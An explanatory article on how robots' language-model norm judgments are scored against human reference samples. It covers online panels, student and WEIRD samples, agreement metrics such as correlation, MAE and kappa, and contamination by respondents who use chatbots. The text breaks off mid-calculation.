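# Which human population serves as the reference for robot norm judgments

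## How a robot's norm judgments are scored against people

A robot that shares a building with people has to behave in ways they accept, such as keeping corridors clear and staying quiet when someone nearby is concentrating. A *norm judgment* is a rating or choice that says how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation. Some developers get these judgments from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers check a model's judgments by asking a group of people about the same situations and measuring how closely the answers agree. The people they ask are the *reference sample*. The *reference population* is the group whose judgments they treat as the standard, which the sample may not represent. A model can agree well with one population and less well with another, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing whose answers the model was compared with.

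### Why robots get norms from language models

Engineers first brought language models into robotics to plan physical tasks such as fetching and cleaning. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* that a model can propose a plan without special training on the task, which saves much of the expert labour that older planning methods need. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, Matthias Scheutz, who runs a human-robot interaction laboratory at Tufts University, gives the example of a hospital robot that is sent to a supply closet and finds the door locked. A model whose training text mentions locked doors may be able to suggest what to do next.

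There are too many social norms for anyone to program into a robot, and most have never been written down as rules. Scheutz proposes starting a robot with the law and a few broad principles, such as politeness, and then having it adapt to the culture and learn local norms.

A developer can also give the robot its local rules directly, but then it is hard to tell whether a well-behaved robot is following those rules or just doing what is customary. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, reverses the house rules in 11 episodes to separate the two. No household or hospital lists everything it expects, however, and when no listed rule applies, the robot relies on whatever the model learned from text.

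In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) point out that norms are often implicit, which could make them hard to learn from text. In their example, a person in a shared kitchen asks for a mug when one mug is clean and two hold leftover coffee. The person almost certainly wants the clean one, unless the request comes during cleanup after an event, in which case the person means the dirty ones. Even the strongest models they tested were inconsistent on such problems.

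### What a norm is, and whose it is

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* discusses what a robot would need in order to handle norms. It defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. As an example, the paper contrasts queuing for coffee, which people demand of each other, with putting milk in it, which many people do but don't demand of others. The paper suggests that a robot's designers supply a starting estimate of how many people obey a norm. The robot would then update the estimate by watching community members and asking them about the norm.

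The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has a more exact version in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that the rule exists and applies in S, and prefers to follow it on two conditions:

- they believe that enough of P follows R in S (Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation);
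- they believe that enough of P expects them to follow R, and perhaps will punish them if they don't (a normative expectation).

The definition of a norm includes the population it applies to. Bicchieri notes that the same rule can be a norm in one population and not in another, and that a population can be as small as a few people or as large as a nation.

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri (2017) defines a person's *reference network* as the people whose behaviour and expectations matter to that person in a particular decision. They might be relatives, co-workers, religious authorities or bystanders, and they need not be physically present. She reports that residents of Brazilian favelas punish stealing within their own group but not stealing outside it. For a nurse deciding whether to interrupt a colleague who is counting out tablets, the network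 is probably the other nurses on the ward and perhaps the pharmacist, rather than the general public.

A robot has no reference network of its own, since it doesn't care what anyone thinks of it. Whoever evaluates the robot has to choose a reference population, and so decide whose expectations the robot should meet.

A further complication is that a survey can measure either personal attitudes ("I think one should do this") or what Bicchieri calls normative expectations ("I believe the people around me think one should do this"), and the two can differ widely. She cites interviews from the early 1970s with landlords in Oregon, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A survey of expectations would have found signs of a norm against renting to such couples that a survey of attitudes would not have found. People can go on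 following a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each assumes that the others believe in it.

A question such as "how appropriate is this behaviour?" can be read as being about the shared standard or about the respondent's own taste. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) argues that people mostly report what they take the shared standard to be, and only secondarily their own taste. That is plausible for belching in church, but it is less safe to assume for robots, because many people have had little chance to learn what others expect of robots.

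### From scenarios to a score

The study by Strimling and colleagues shows the usual procedure, although it concerns only norms between humans. Its 555 scenarios combine each of 37 behaviours, such as laughing or talking on the phone, with each of 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview. The human ratings came from 555 people in the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers averaged the roughly 40 ratings that each scenario received. They then asked the model GPT-4.5 to rate every scenario five times and averaged those ratings too.

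The model's averages accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages, and were closer to them than any individual participant's ratings were. Some errors were still large. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0, while the model rated it about 1.3, perhaps because the word "mumbling" sounds bad even though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

Studies of robots follow the same steps with different scenarios. Wachowiak and colleagues reran three human-robot interaction studies, which had 186, 126 and 239 participants, on the models of the time. In one item, a robot nurse brings a big present to a sick boy in hospital, and the model rates how desirable this is from −5 to 5. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's in two of the studies. The remaining study measured whether people judge a behaviour differently when a robot does it instead of a human, and no model's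 answers correlated strongly with people's. A good score on human norms therefore doesn't establish that a model will also score well on norms for robots.

The two teams also asked their models different questions. Wachowiak and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment of how appropriate (here, how desirable) a behaviour is (an *own-judgment prompt*). Strimling and colleagues asked the model to predict the average answer of a named population, in this case US respondents (a *prediction prompt*). A prediction prompt tests the model's knowledge of a group, while an own-judgment prompt is closer to what happens when a robot acts on a model's plan and nobody has told the model whose norms apply.

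Leaving the population out of the prompt does not make a model's answer neutral. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models rate 150 everyday scenarios with no society named, then compared the ratings with the same models' predictions for 90 named societies. In three models, the unlabelled ratings were closest to the predictions for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But the unlabelled ratings were not unusually close to Americans' actual survey answers, and the United States ranked between 4th and 24th by that measure. Each model therefore seems to default to its own estimate of American norms.

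Strimling and colleagues asked their model to predict the average rating but asked participants for their own ratings, so anyone who disagreed with the majority counted as inaccurate. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this mismatch by asking 320 people to estimate the American ratings, as the models did. The six models in that study still clearly beat the average person.

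### Correlation and mean absolute error

An *agreement score* measures how close a model's judgments are to those of the reference sample. Correlation, written r, measures how consistently the model's ratings rise and fall with people's. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that plotting one set of ratings against the other gives a straight rising line. *Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the two sets, in points on the rating scale, so lower is better. A model that rated every behaviour one point lower than people did would have a perfect correlation and an MAE of 1.

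The two scores can rank models differently. In the tests by Strimling and colleagues, GPT-5's judgments explained 91% of the variation in the American averages, slightly more than GPT-4.5's, but its typical error was larger (0.81 points against 0.68 for GPT-4.5).

An invented example shows how the reference population affects both numbers. Suppose a hospital wants to use a delivery robot on one ward. The ward is the *deployment site*, the place where the robot works, together with the people who use, work in or pass through that place. The developer has average ratings from 0 to 9 for five behaviours from an *online panel*, a pool of people paid to answer surveys over the internet. Someone then asks people on the ward to rate the same behaviours on the same scale.

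| Behaviour (all ratings invented) | Online panel | Ward | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind a moving bed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Announce its arrival aloud | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Enter a room whose door is ajar | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Interrupt a nurse preparing medication | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Block a corridor while rerouting | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The model's answers correlate with the panel's ratings at about 0.99, with an MAE of 0.2. The same answers correlate with the ward's ratings at about 0.76, with an MAE of 1.2. Half of the total error on the ward comes from one behaviour, announcing arrival aloud, which the panel finds courteous but the ward does not, perhaps because patients are asleep. A developer who had only the panel's ratings could not detect this disagreement.

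The choice of score also matters. Wachowiak and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the ratings. By that measure, the invented model would score 1.0 against the panel and 0.9 against the ward, so the gap between the two would be small.

### Where the population gets in

Strimling and colleagues' ratings came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the recruiters aimed for a balance of gender, age, politics and education. The survey behind the comparison of 90 societies used *convenience samples*, meaning people who were easy to recruit. On average, 70% of each society's respondents were students.

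Language affects both the human judgments and the model's. A questionnaire leaves out anyone who can't read it, and a model may answer differently when the prompt is in another language. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the local languages of 16 societies and found that errors were 0.02 to 0.11 points smaller on a scale five points wide.

Exclusion rules get less attention, though they can change the standard substantially. Researchers often drop participants who fail attention checks, and they can also drop scenarios. Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes in which a robot has to work out which object a person means, and showed them to 210 people from Prolific. They kept the 51 in which the answer they expected got the most votes or tied for the most. This is reasonable if the aim is a set of scenes with a defensible right answer, but it also removes the cases where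 the sample disagreed with the researchers. A different sample might well have left a different set.

Averaging, the last step, hides disagreement. If half of a sample rates a behaviour 9 and the other half rates it 1, the average is 5, which nobody chose. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the individual answers of 100 people, who filled in a Chinese questionnaire about companion robots at home. On average, the most popular action in a scenario received only 51.5% of the choices. In one scenario, the robot's battery is low and it will have to move in about 25 minutes. Twelve of 17 people said that keeping someone quiet company was appropriate, but only one picked it as the best action. So even with the same people, the standard depends on whether researchers ask what is acceptable or what is best.

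Several populations could serve as the reference for a robot. Online panels are quick to reach, and robot studies such as that of Abrams and colleagues already use them. University students are close at hand for academic researchers, many of whom work in Western countries. A representative sample of a country's adults could represent the norms of that society as a whole. The public of another society matters when a company sells the robot abroad. The people at the deployment site, such as the nurses, patients, cleaners and visitors on one ward, will have to live with what the robot does.

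## Paid online respondents as the standard

Many of the people whose judgments serve as the standard for robots took part through one of two websites, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. MTurk pays people small sums for short tasks of any kind, while Prolific specialises in research studies. Neither provides a random sample of a country's population, because participants choose to join the site and then choose which studies to take.

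### Why researchers use panels

Paid online respondents are obviously attractive because they are cheap. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) paid 321 Americans on Prolific £0.40 each for a study of about three minutes using pictures of a robot, a total of less than £130 before Prolific's fees. Abrams and colleagues paid their 210 participants a dollar each for five minutes.

Panels are also fast. *What Should a Robot Do?* (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared people's views on robot deception with those of language models, and collected all 100 of its MTurk responses on one day.

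Paid online respondents also vary widely in age. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 MTurk participants aged 18 to 74 watched videos of a robot failing to hand over a cup. Few laboratories could recruit people across that age range for an in-person study. Videos and written scenarios also let researchers ask about situations that would be unsafe to stage, such as a robot lying to an older person about medication.

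Lebrun and colleagues sampled panel members to match the US population in age, gender and race. This corrects for some of the differences between panel members and other Americans, but not all. People who sign up to answer surveys for very little money may think differently from people of the same age, gender and race who never would.

### Three robot studies rerun on language models

Wachowiak and colleagues give the exact version of each GPT model, but they don't say how the original researchers in the three robot studies they reran found their 186, 126 and 239 participants, or which countries those participants lived in. The paper reports how well GPT-4 agrees with these people, but readers can't tell from it what population they might represent.

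The sample of 186 comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), which showed participants 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or getting stuck. In one, a robot drives between two people who are talking and forces them to step back. Participants then rated six things the robot could do next, such as apologising, explaining why it acted as it did, asking for help or carrying on without comment.

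GPT-4's rank correlation with these ratings averaged 0.82, ranging from 0.66 for carrying on without comment to 0.94 for asking for help. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 16 situations. For example, the correlation for explaining why was 0.81, and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

A robot that followed GPT-4's ratings would also talk much more than people want. On the five-point scale, GPT-4's ratings for describing what is happening and announcing the next action averaged 1.8 points higher than people's, a difference that rank correlation does not measure.

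GPT-4 also received different material from the participants, reading short descriptions of the videos they watched. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave frames from the videos to an early-2024 version of GPT-4 that could process images, the average correlation fell to 0.57. That version described only half of the videos correctly, so the drop probably has more to do with perception than with norms.

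The other two samples come from work by de Graaf and Malle, who asked people how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were. For behaviours that people judge similarly whether a robot or a human performs them, GPT-4's average correlation with people's ratings was 0.83. Rewording the descriptions barely changed this (0.81), which suggests that the model had not simply memorised published ratings.

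For behaviours that people judge differently when a robot rather than a human performs them, the researchers correlated the size of the difference in the models' ratings with its size in people's ratings. GPT-4's correlation was 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise. The models tended to give a behaviour the same score whoever performed it. The human differences are also noisier than the average ratings, because each participant judged only robots or only humans, so each difference contains the sampling error of two groups.

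The original study tested whether the 186 participants' personal characteristics, such as their general attitude towards robots, predicted which robot responses they preferred, and found no significant correlations. This is some reason to think that a different mix of similar people would give similar answers, but it provides little evidence about people unlike anyone in the sample. Researchers could test this by repeating the study elsewhere, since the repository *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024) makes the questionnaire, videos and anonymous answers public.

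### Nine people per scene

Abrams and colleagues asked Prolific participants which object a person means when giving a robot an ambiguous instruction. The participants were aged 21 to 69 and roughly balanced by gender. The paper doesn't include their country. Each participant judged six scenes, so each scene received only nine or ten answers.

A program generated 9,000 test items from the 51 of 120 scenes in which the expected object won or tied the vote. It varied details such as the type of object but kept the properties that mattered, such as "clean" or "dirty". Nobody asked another group of people about the new items.

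The items cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms, with 1,000 items for each. The human evidence behind each thousand varies a lot, as these five groups show:

| Norm or conflict | Scenes kept | Human answers | Chose only the expected object | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve with clean items | 16 | 145 | 58.6% | 0.215 |
| Clean the items that are dirty | 10 | 88 | 48.9% | 0.166 |
| Don't serve with decorative items | 2 | 17 | 52.9% | −0.113 |
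| Don't clean items someone is using | 2 | 17 | 64.7% | −0.112 |
| In a library, pick up dirty items before books | 5 | 45 | 31.1% | −0.013 |

For decorative items and items in use, 2,000 test items rest on four scenes and 34 answers.

Participants could select several objects. The share who chose only the expected object ranged from 31% to 65% across the nine groups and was 50% overall (230 of 460 answers). Another 34% of answers included the expected object among others, and 16% left it out. These figures cover only the 51 scenes kept after the vote, so agreement across the original 120 was presumably lower.

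Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If P is the share of pairs of people who agree, and C is the share who would agree by chance, then

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The values in this study range from −0.113 to 0.215, which looks like almost no agreement.

But kappa can be near zero even when people mostly agree. Suppose nine people judge each of two scenes, and eight of the nine select the expected object in both. In each scene, 28 of the 36 pairs of people agree, or 78%. If everyone selected the expected object eight times out of nine whatever the scene, pairs would agree 80% of the time by chance. Kappa is then about −0.125, because the answers don't vary between the scenes. The match rates are therefore better evidence of disagreement than the kappas, and they show considerable disagreement.

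Nine people are also too few to settle a close question. Suppose 55% of a population prefers object A and 45% prefers object B. The chance that at least five of nine randomly chosen people prefer A is

Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(9−k) ≈ 0.62,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. So 38% of the time, the vote would make the less popular answer the standard. Getting the right majority 95% of the time would take about 270 people per scene. With 120 scenes and six scenes per person, that means 5,400 participants instead of 210. Clearer preferences need fewer people: if 70% of the population prefers A, nine people get it right 90% of the time.

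The actual scenes were harder to settle than this because each had five to seven objects. When the votes were spread out, an object could win with three or four votes.

On the 51 scenes that people had judged, the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, chose the expected object between 39% and 69% of the time. Only half of the human answers named that object alone. The comparison isn't exact, since people could hedge by selecting several objects, and counting those answers as correct would raise the human figure to 84%. By either count, 100% is not a realistic estimate of how an ordinary participant would score.

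On the 9,000 items, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 60% to 99.6% when the researchers added their list of norms to the prompt. The answer key reflects that list, and the participants' role was to veto scenes where the list gave an unpopular answer.

### When the majority is 43 to 39

Rogers and colleagues also scored models against a majority vote on whether a robot should deceive someone. In two high-risk scenarios, the robot helps an older adult sort pills or teaches a child to swim. In two low-risk scenarios, it plays a game with an older adult or a child, and could lose on purpose or let them break the rules.

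The researchers kept 82 of their 100 MTurk responses. These participants were 59% men and 78% White, with an average age of 41. The paper reports their education but not their country. Participants judged what a robot may tell a child or an older person, mostly from the viewpoint of an onlooker.

People and models mostly agreed that the robot shouldn't lie when the stakes are high. GPT-4 matched the human majority more often than the other five models, and disagreed with it on only two questions, both about whether the robot should deliberately lose after the child makes a bad move. GPT-4 recommended losing, but 54% of people opposed it when the child was calm and 52% when the child was frustrated.

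With 82 people, those percentages correspond to votes of 44 to 38 and 43 to 39. The margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so neither vote shows which view is more common among MTurk workers or in any other population. If three people had changed their answers about the frustrated child, GPT-4 would have matched the majority. Under a yes-or-no score, this mismatch counts the same as recommending a lie that nearly everyone opposes.

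The study also compared the reasons people and models gave. For the game with an older adult, the most common human view was that lying is always fine, because the game is for fun and nothing serious depends on it. No model gave those reasons. But only 39% of participants held that view, and another 32% said it depends on the circumstances.

### Predicting the average American

Strimling and colleagues recruited a much larger panel sample through Prolific in January 2023 and specified that the 555 participants were American. The study concerns norms between humans, but it is the strongest evidence that language models can predict a panel's answers.

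GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any participant did, but predicting an average is much easier than matching it with a single opinion. If four people rate a behaviour 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 6. Someone who predicts 6 has no error, while the four people miss by 3, 1, 1 and 3 points, even though each reported their own opinion accurately.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the study's published figures. Each average came from about 40 ratings and had a typical standard error of 0.32 points. Multiplying by the square root of 40 gives a standard deviation of about 2 points between individuals. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical participant would differ from the average by about 1.6 points, while GPT-4.5's mean absolute error was 0.68.

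Participants also had to answer in whole numbers, while the model could use decimals. Strimling and colleagues rounded the model's answers to check whether this difference explained the result. GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people.

GPT-4.5 predicts the panel's averages better than any one member does, but a second panel would be a more demanding comparison. The averages of two groups of 40 people from the same population would typically differ by about 0.36 points from sampling error alone. By that estimate, GPT-4.5's error was nearly twice what a new sample of Americans on Prolific would produce.

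The largest errors are easier to understand than the averages. The table shows how far each model's prediction was above (+) or below (−) the human average, on the scale from 0 to 9:

| Behaviour | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | −4.7 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Reading in church | 6.4 | −3.7 | +1.6 | −4.1 | −1.5 |
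| Running at a football game | 4.6 | +3.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | −2.6 | −0.2 | −5.7 | −4.9 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.5 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people associated reading in church with hymns, prayers and scripture, while the models treated it as a private activity that would be rude during a service. The question doesn't specify what the person is reading, so respondents fill in such details from their own experience. A sample familiar with different kinds of religious service might well give a different average.

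When one model rated a behaviour too high, the others tended to do so as well, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* found the same pattern and reports that averaging several models' estimates therefore improved accuracy very little. The people in that study often chose an extreme rating, even though the task was to estimate an average.

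### Who annotated NormBank and EgoNormia

Some collections of norms are meant as general resources for robots and other AI systems. One of them, NormBank (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), contains 155,000 norms about human behaviour. One norm might be that drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work. The annotators were experienced, English-speaking MTurk workers in the United States whose earlier clients had accepted at least 98% of their work.

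The annotators were also much better trained than ordinary survey respondents. They had to pass a test and then submit practice work, and the researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each submission. Typical pay was $30 an hour. This training makes careless answers less likely, but it also teaches annotators what the researchers consider a good answer. The resulting judgments are therefore closer to the work of a small trained staff than to a survey of American opinion.

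Annotators received a behaviour and a setting, and described circumstances in which people would expect the behaviour, accept it or find it out of place. They did not rate fixed scenarios. GPT-3 had proposed many of the behaviours and roles. The circumstances could include the country, so workers in the United States also wrote down norms for other countries.

When other evaluators checked a sample of the entries, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in age, profession and worldview. One annotator, who seemed to know a Cambodian New Year tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal on that day. Another, who didn't know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. A majority vote among people who don't know a custom would get it wrong, however carefully they worked. The researchers released the annotators'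 answers to questionnaires on politics and moral values with the data, so others can study some of these differences.

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,853 questions about what someone should do next in a video filmed from that person's point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. An AI model wrote the possible actions, and two human validators checked each question and its answer. When the validators disagreed, the researchers decided the answer themselves.

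The standard for each question is thus the judgment of two people, or of the researchers. People scored 92.4% on the benchmark, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%. The human score is high partly because the researchers aimed for questions on which people agree, and removed 58% of the initial material through filtering and checking. Both this score and the 50% match rate for Abrams and colleagues' scenes depend on which cases each team kept and how it counted, so neither measures how often people agree about everyday situations.

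### Respondents who answer with a chatbot

The people on a panel also have to give their own answers. Someone who earns a dollar for five minutes' work has a reason to paste the questions into a chatbot, and ordinary quality checks may not catch it. Rogers and colleagues excluded responses that were incomplete or didn't follow the instructions, but a chatbot's answer would usually pass both checks.

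For most surveys this adds error. When the survey is the standard for a language model, it also makes the model look better than it is. Let H be the average rating that people would give a behaviour, M the rating from the model under test, and s the share of answers that respondents took from that same model. The survey's average is then

(1 − s)H + sM,

and the gap between the model and the survey is

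M − [(1 − s)H + sM] = (1 − s)(M − H).

If a fifth of the answers come from the model, every gap shrinks to 80% of its true size, and so does the mean absolute error. A measured error of 0.68 would then mean a true error of 0.85. Recruiting more people doesn't correct this, because the share s of answers that come from the model stays the same.

Respondents who copy a model's answers can reverse a majority vote. In the earlier example, 55% of the population prefer A to B. If the model picks B and a fifth of respondents copy it, support for A falls to 44%. The chance that A wins a vote of nine people drops from 62% to 36%, so the model's answer would usually become the standard.

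Respondents who answer with one model can make another look more accurate, because different models make similar mistakes. Strimling and colleagues' participants gave reading in class an average of 7.9, and Claude Sonnet 4's prediction was 5.7 points too low. If a fifth of a new panel answered with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose prediction was also far too low, the panel's average would fall to 6.9. Claude's error would shrink to 4.8 points even though its prediction was the same. A developer comparing models could then favour the one that respondents use, or one that resembles it.

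One precaution is to use answers collected before the model existed. Strimling and colleagues' ratings predate GPT-4.5 by two years, so no participant can have copied them from it. Rogers and colleagues ran their survey in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. But old answers go out of date. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 90 societies, found that even norms between humans have shifted. Expectations of robots may change faster as more people meet them.

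## Students and Western participants in robot research

Most robot research has not relied on online respondents. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction and found only 77 that were reported as online. Students are the easiest people to recruit when participants have to visit a university laboratory to meet a robot, and most of these laboratories are in rich countries.

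### What the WEIRD critique claims

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, introduced the label *WEIRD* for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

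Henrich and colleagues write that a narrow sample can still give the right answer about people in general if there is good evidence that people vary little in the trait, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. They compare industrialised societies with small-scale ones, Western societies with others, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. On many measures, including visual illusions, fairness and moral reasoning, WEIRD people were near one end of the range.

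The paper predicts many similarities between people in different societies, and takes no position on whether the differences come from culture, environment or genes. It reviews only traits that researchers had assumed to be universal, and leaves out values and personality, which people generally expect to vary.

Norms are more like values in this respect, since hardly anyone thinks the rules about noise or queuing are the same everywhere. The review is therefore a good reason not to assume that Western students' views about robots are typical, though it offers no direct evidence that they are unusual.

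Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that the imbalance does serious harm, but suggest that some apparent differences between populations arise because people interpret the task differently, as in economic games where participants divide real money. The same could easily happen with robots. A student asked whether a robot should announce its arrival may picture a small talking humanoid, while a nurse may picture the delivery cart on the ward. Their ratings would then differ, as would a model's agreement score with each, but describing the robot better might remove the difference.

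### Who takes part in robot studies

Seaborn and colleagues covered the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction from 2006 to 2022. They recorded what each study reported about its participants:

| Detail | Studies that reported it, of 827 | What those studies show |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the study | 259 (31%) | 203 of 272 locations (75%) were Western |
| Nationality | 74 (9%) | 7,902 of 9,977 participants (79%) were Western nationals |
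| Education | 270 (33%) | 239 studies included people with higher education, 46 people with less |
| Average age | 391 (47%) | In 134 studies (34%), the average was 24 or under |

The 75% is close to the figure for human-computer interaction, where *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) found that 73% of findings at the main conference came from Western samples. By this measure both fields are less Western than psychology was, but the non-Western locations in robot research are concentrated in Japan, which accounts for 42 of the 69. China and India account for one each.

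Seaborn and colleagues also divided each country's share of the participants by its share of the world's population, so a ratio of 1 means proportional representation. The ratio was about 15 for the United States and 8 for Japan, but 0.12 for China and 0.10 for India. The ratios for small countries are unreliable. Ireland's, the highest at 34, is based on 213 people.

All of these figures describe a minority of the research. Assuming each of the 568 studies that gave no location took place in a single country, the Western share of locations would be 92% if all of those countries were Western and 24% if none were. The true share is probably not close to either limit, but nobody knows whether the 75% found among reported locations is too high or too low. A team in Kazakhstan may be more likely to mention where it worked than a team in Pittsburgh, in which case the true share is higher. Nationality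 is even less certain, because the studies that reported gender had 55,032 participants, more than five times the number whose nationality is known.

Lack of space explains only some of the omissions. In papers of up to four pages, 24% of studies gave a location or nationality, compared with 40% in longer papers.

Samples were young, but many included people older than typical undergraduates. A third of the studies that reported an average age had an average of 24 or under. Of the 332 studies that reported both a minimum and a maximum age, 44 recruited nobody over 24.

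Later reviews of narrower topics find a similar pattern. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026) examines 33 studies since 2015 that used virtual or augmented reality to study social robots. At least 616 of their 1,083 participants were university students, and 653 took part in a university laboratory, compared with 76 in public spaces. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of how unsettling robots and virtual characters affect trust, counts 16 studies with participants from the United States, 15 from Europe and 12 from Asia. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) notes that most reported deployments of robots outside the laboratory are in Western and industrialised countries.

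Reporting may improve. *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?* (2022) called on robot researchers to describe their participants in enough detail for others to judge and repeat the work. *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* (2025) presents a form that conferences could ask authors to complete when submitting a paper. Nine researchers who reviewed the form thought it would be valuable, but it will help only if conferences adopt it.

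### Do students answer differently from other people?

Students' dominance in robot research affects a model's score only if students rate a robot's behaviour differently from other people. The best general evidence comes from outside robotics. Henrich and colleagues describe a 2001 analysis by Peterson that combined existing meta-analyses covering more than 7,000 studies and 650,000 people. For about half of the phenomena, students and non-student adults differed in the size or direction of the effect. Peterson found no clear pattern in when they differed, so researchers had no simple correction to apply to student data.

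Many of Peterson's non-student samples were narrow groups, such as housewives. Hanel and Vione (2016), in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, used better comparison groups from the World Values Survey, which interviews broad samples of adults. They compared 6,352 students with 78,385 other people in 59 countries on five measures of personality and seven of attitudes.

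The researchers expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Most values were between −0.5 and 0.5, and the largest was about 0.8. Students scored above the public in some countries and below it in others, so the differences nearly cancelled out when averaged across countries. Neither of the cultural measures they tried, roughly individualism and collectivism, explained much of this variation.

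The three measures of moral attitudes are the closest to norm judgments. Participants said how justifiable they found various behaviours, from accepting a bribe to having an abortion. On average, students were slightly more accepting of dishonest or illegal behaviour (d = 0.18) and of behaviour in sexual and personal matters (d = 0.21), and they barely differed on domestic violence (d = 0.06).

Differences of this size could matter for a robot's agreement score. Strimling and colleagues' American ratings had a spread of roughly 2 points, so d = 0.2 would put student and public averages about 0.4 points apart, and d = 0.5 would put them about 1 point apart. In some countries, replacing the public with students could therefore change the standard by more than GPT-4.5's typical error of 0.68.

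Hanel and Vione conclude that researchers cannot generalise from students to the public on these measures, and note that only 23 of their 537 comparisons gave strong evidence of no difference. That is a harsh reading of their results, because another 299 comparisons gave moderate evidence of no difference, while 175 gave moderate or strong evidence of one. With about 106 students per country, the test could hardly produce strong evidence of no difference. We estimate that even identical averages would fall just short of the threshold. A fairer reading is that students matched the public in more than half of the comparisons and differed in about a third, and that nobody could predict which comparisons would differ.

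These errors can become larger when researchers compare countries. In one example, Chinese students scored much higher than Pakistani students on openness to new experiences (d = 1.38), but the general publics of the two countries barely differed (d = 0.15). The measure of openness had only two questions and low reliability, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a robotics company that surveyed students in two countries could adapt its robot to a national difference that exists mainly between the students.

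### Students in the 90-society benchmark

Eriksson and colleagues faced the same problem in their test of language models, because students made up 70% of the average society's sample in the 90-society survey of norms between humans. In 54 societies, the survey had enough students for a separate analysis, with an average of at least 20 student ratings per scenario. For each scenario, they correlated the student averages with the full-sample averages across those societies. The typical correlation was 0.98, and they describe the two sets of averages as almost identical.

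They also asked GPT-5 to predict how university students in a society would answer, instead of how people there would answer in general. The new estimates correlated at only 0.73 with the old ones, so the wording did change the model's answers, but it hardly improved them. Compared with the students' actual averages, the student prompt scored 0.30 and the general prompt 0.28.

The 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the full sample includes the students. To compare students with other people, we need the correlation between students and non-students, which the paper doesn't report. Our own calculation shows how different the two correlations can be.

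Let S be the students' average in a society, N the non-students' average, and p the share of students. The full-sample average is

F = pS + (1 − p)N.

Suppose that S and N vary equally across societies and correlate at r, and ignore sampling noise. The correlation between S and F is then

corr(S, F) = [p + (1 − p)r] / √[p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)r].

With 70% students and r = 0.8, this gives

(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) / √(0.49 + 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.8) = 0.94 / 0.957 ≈ 0.98.

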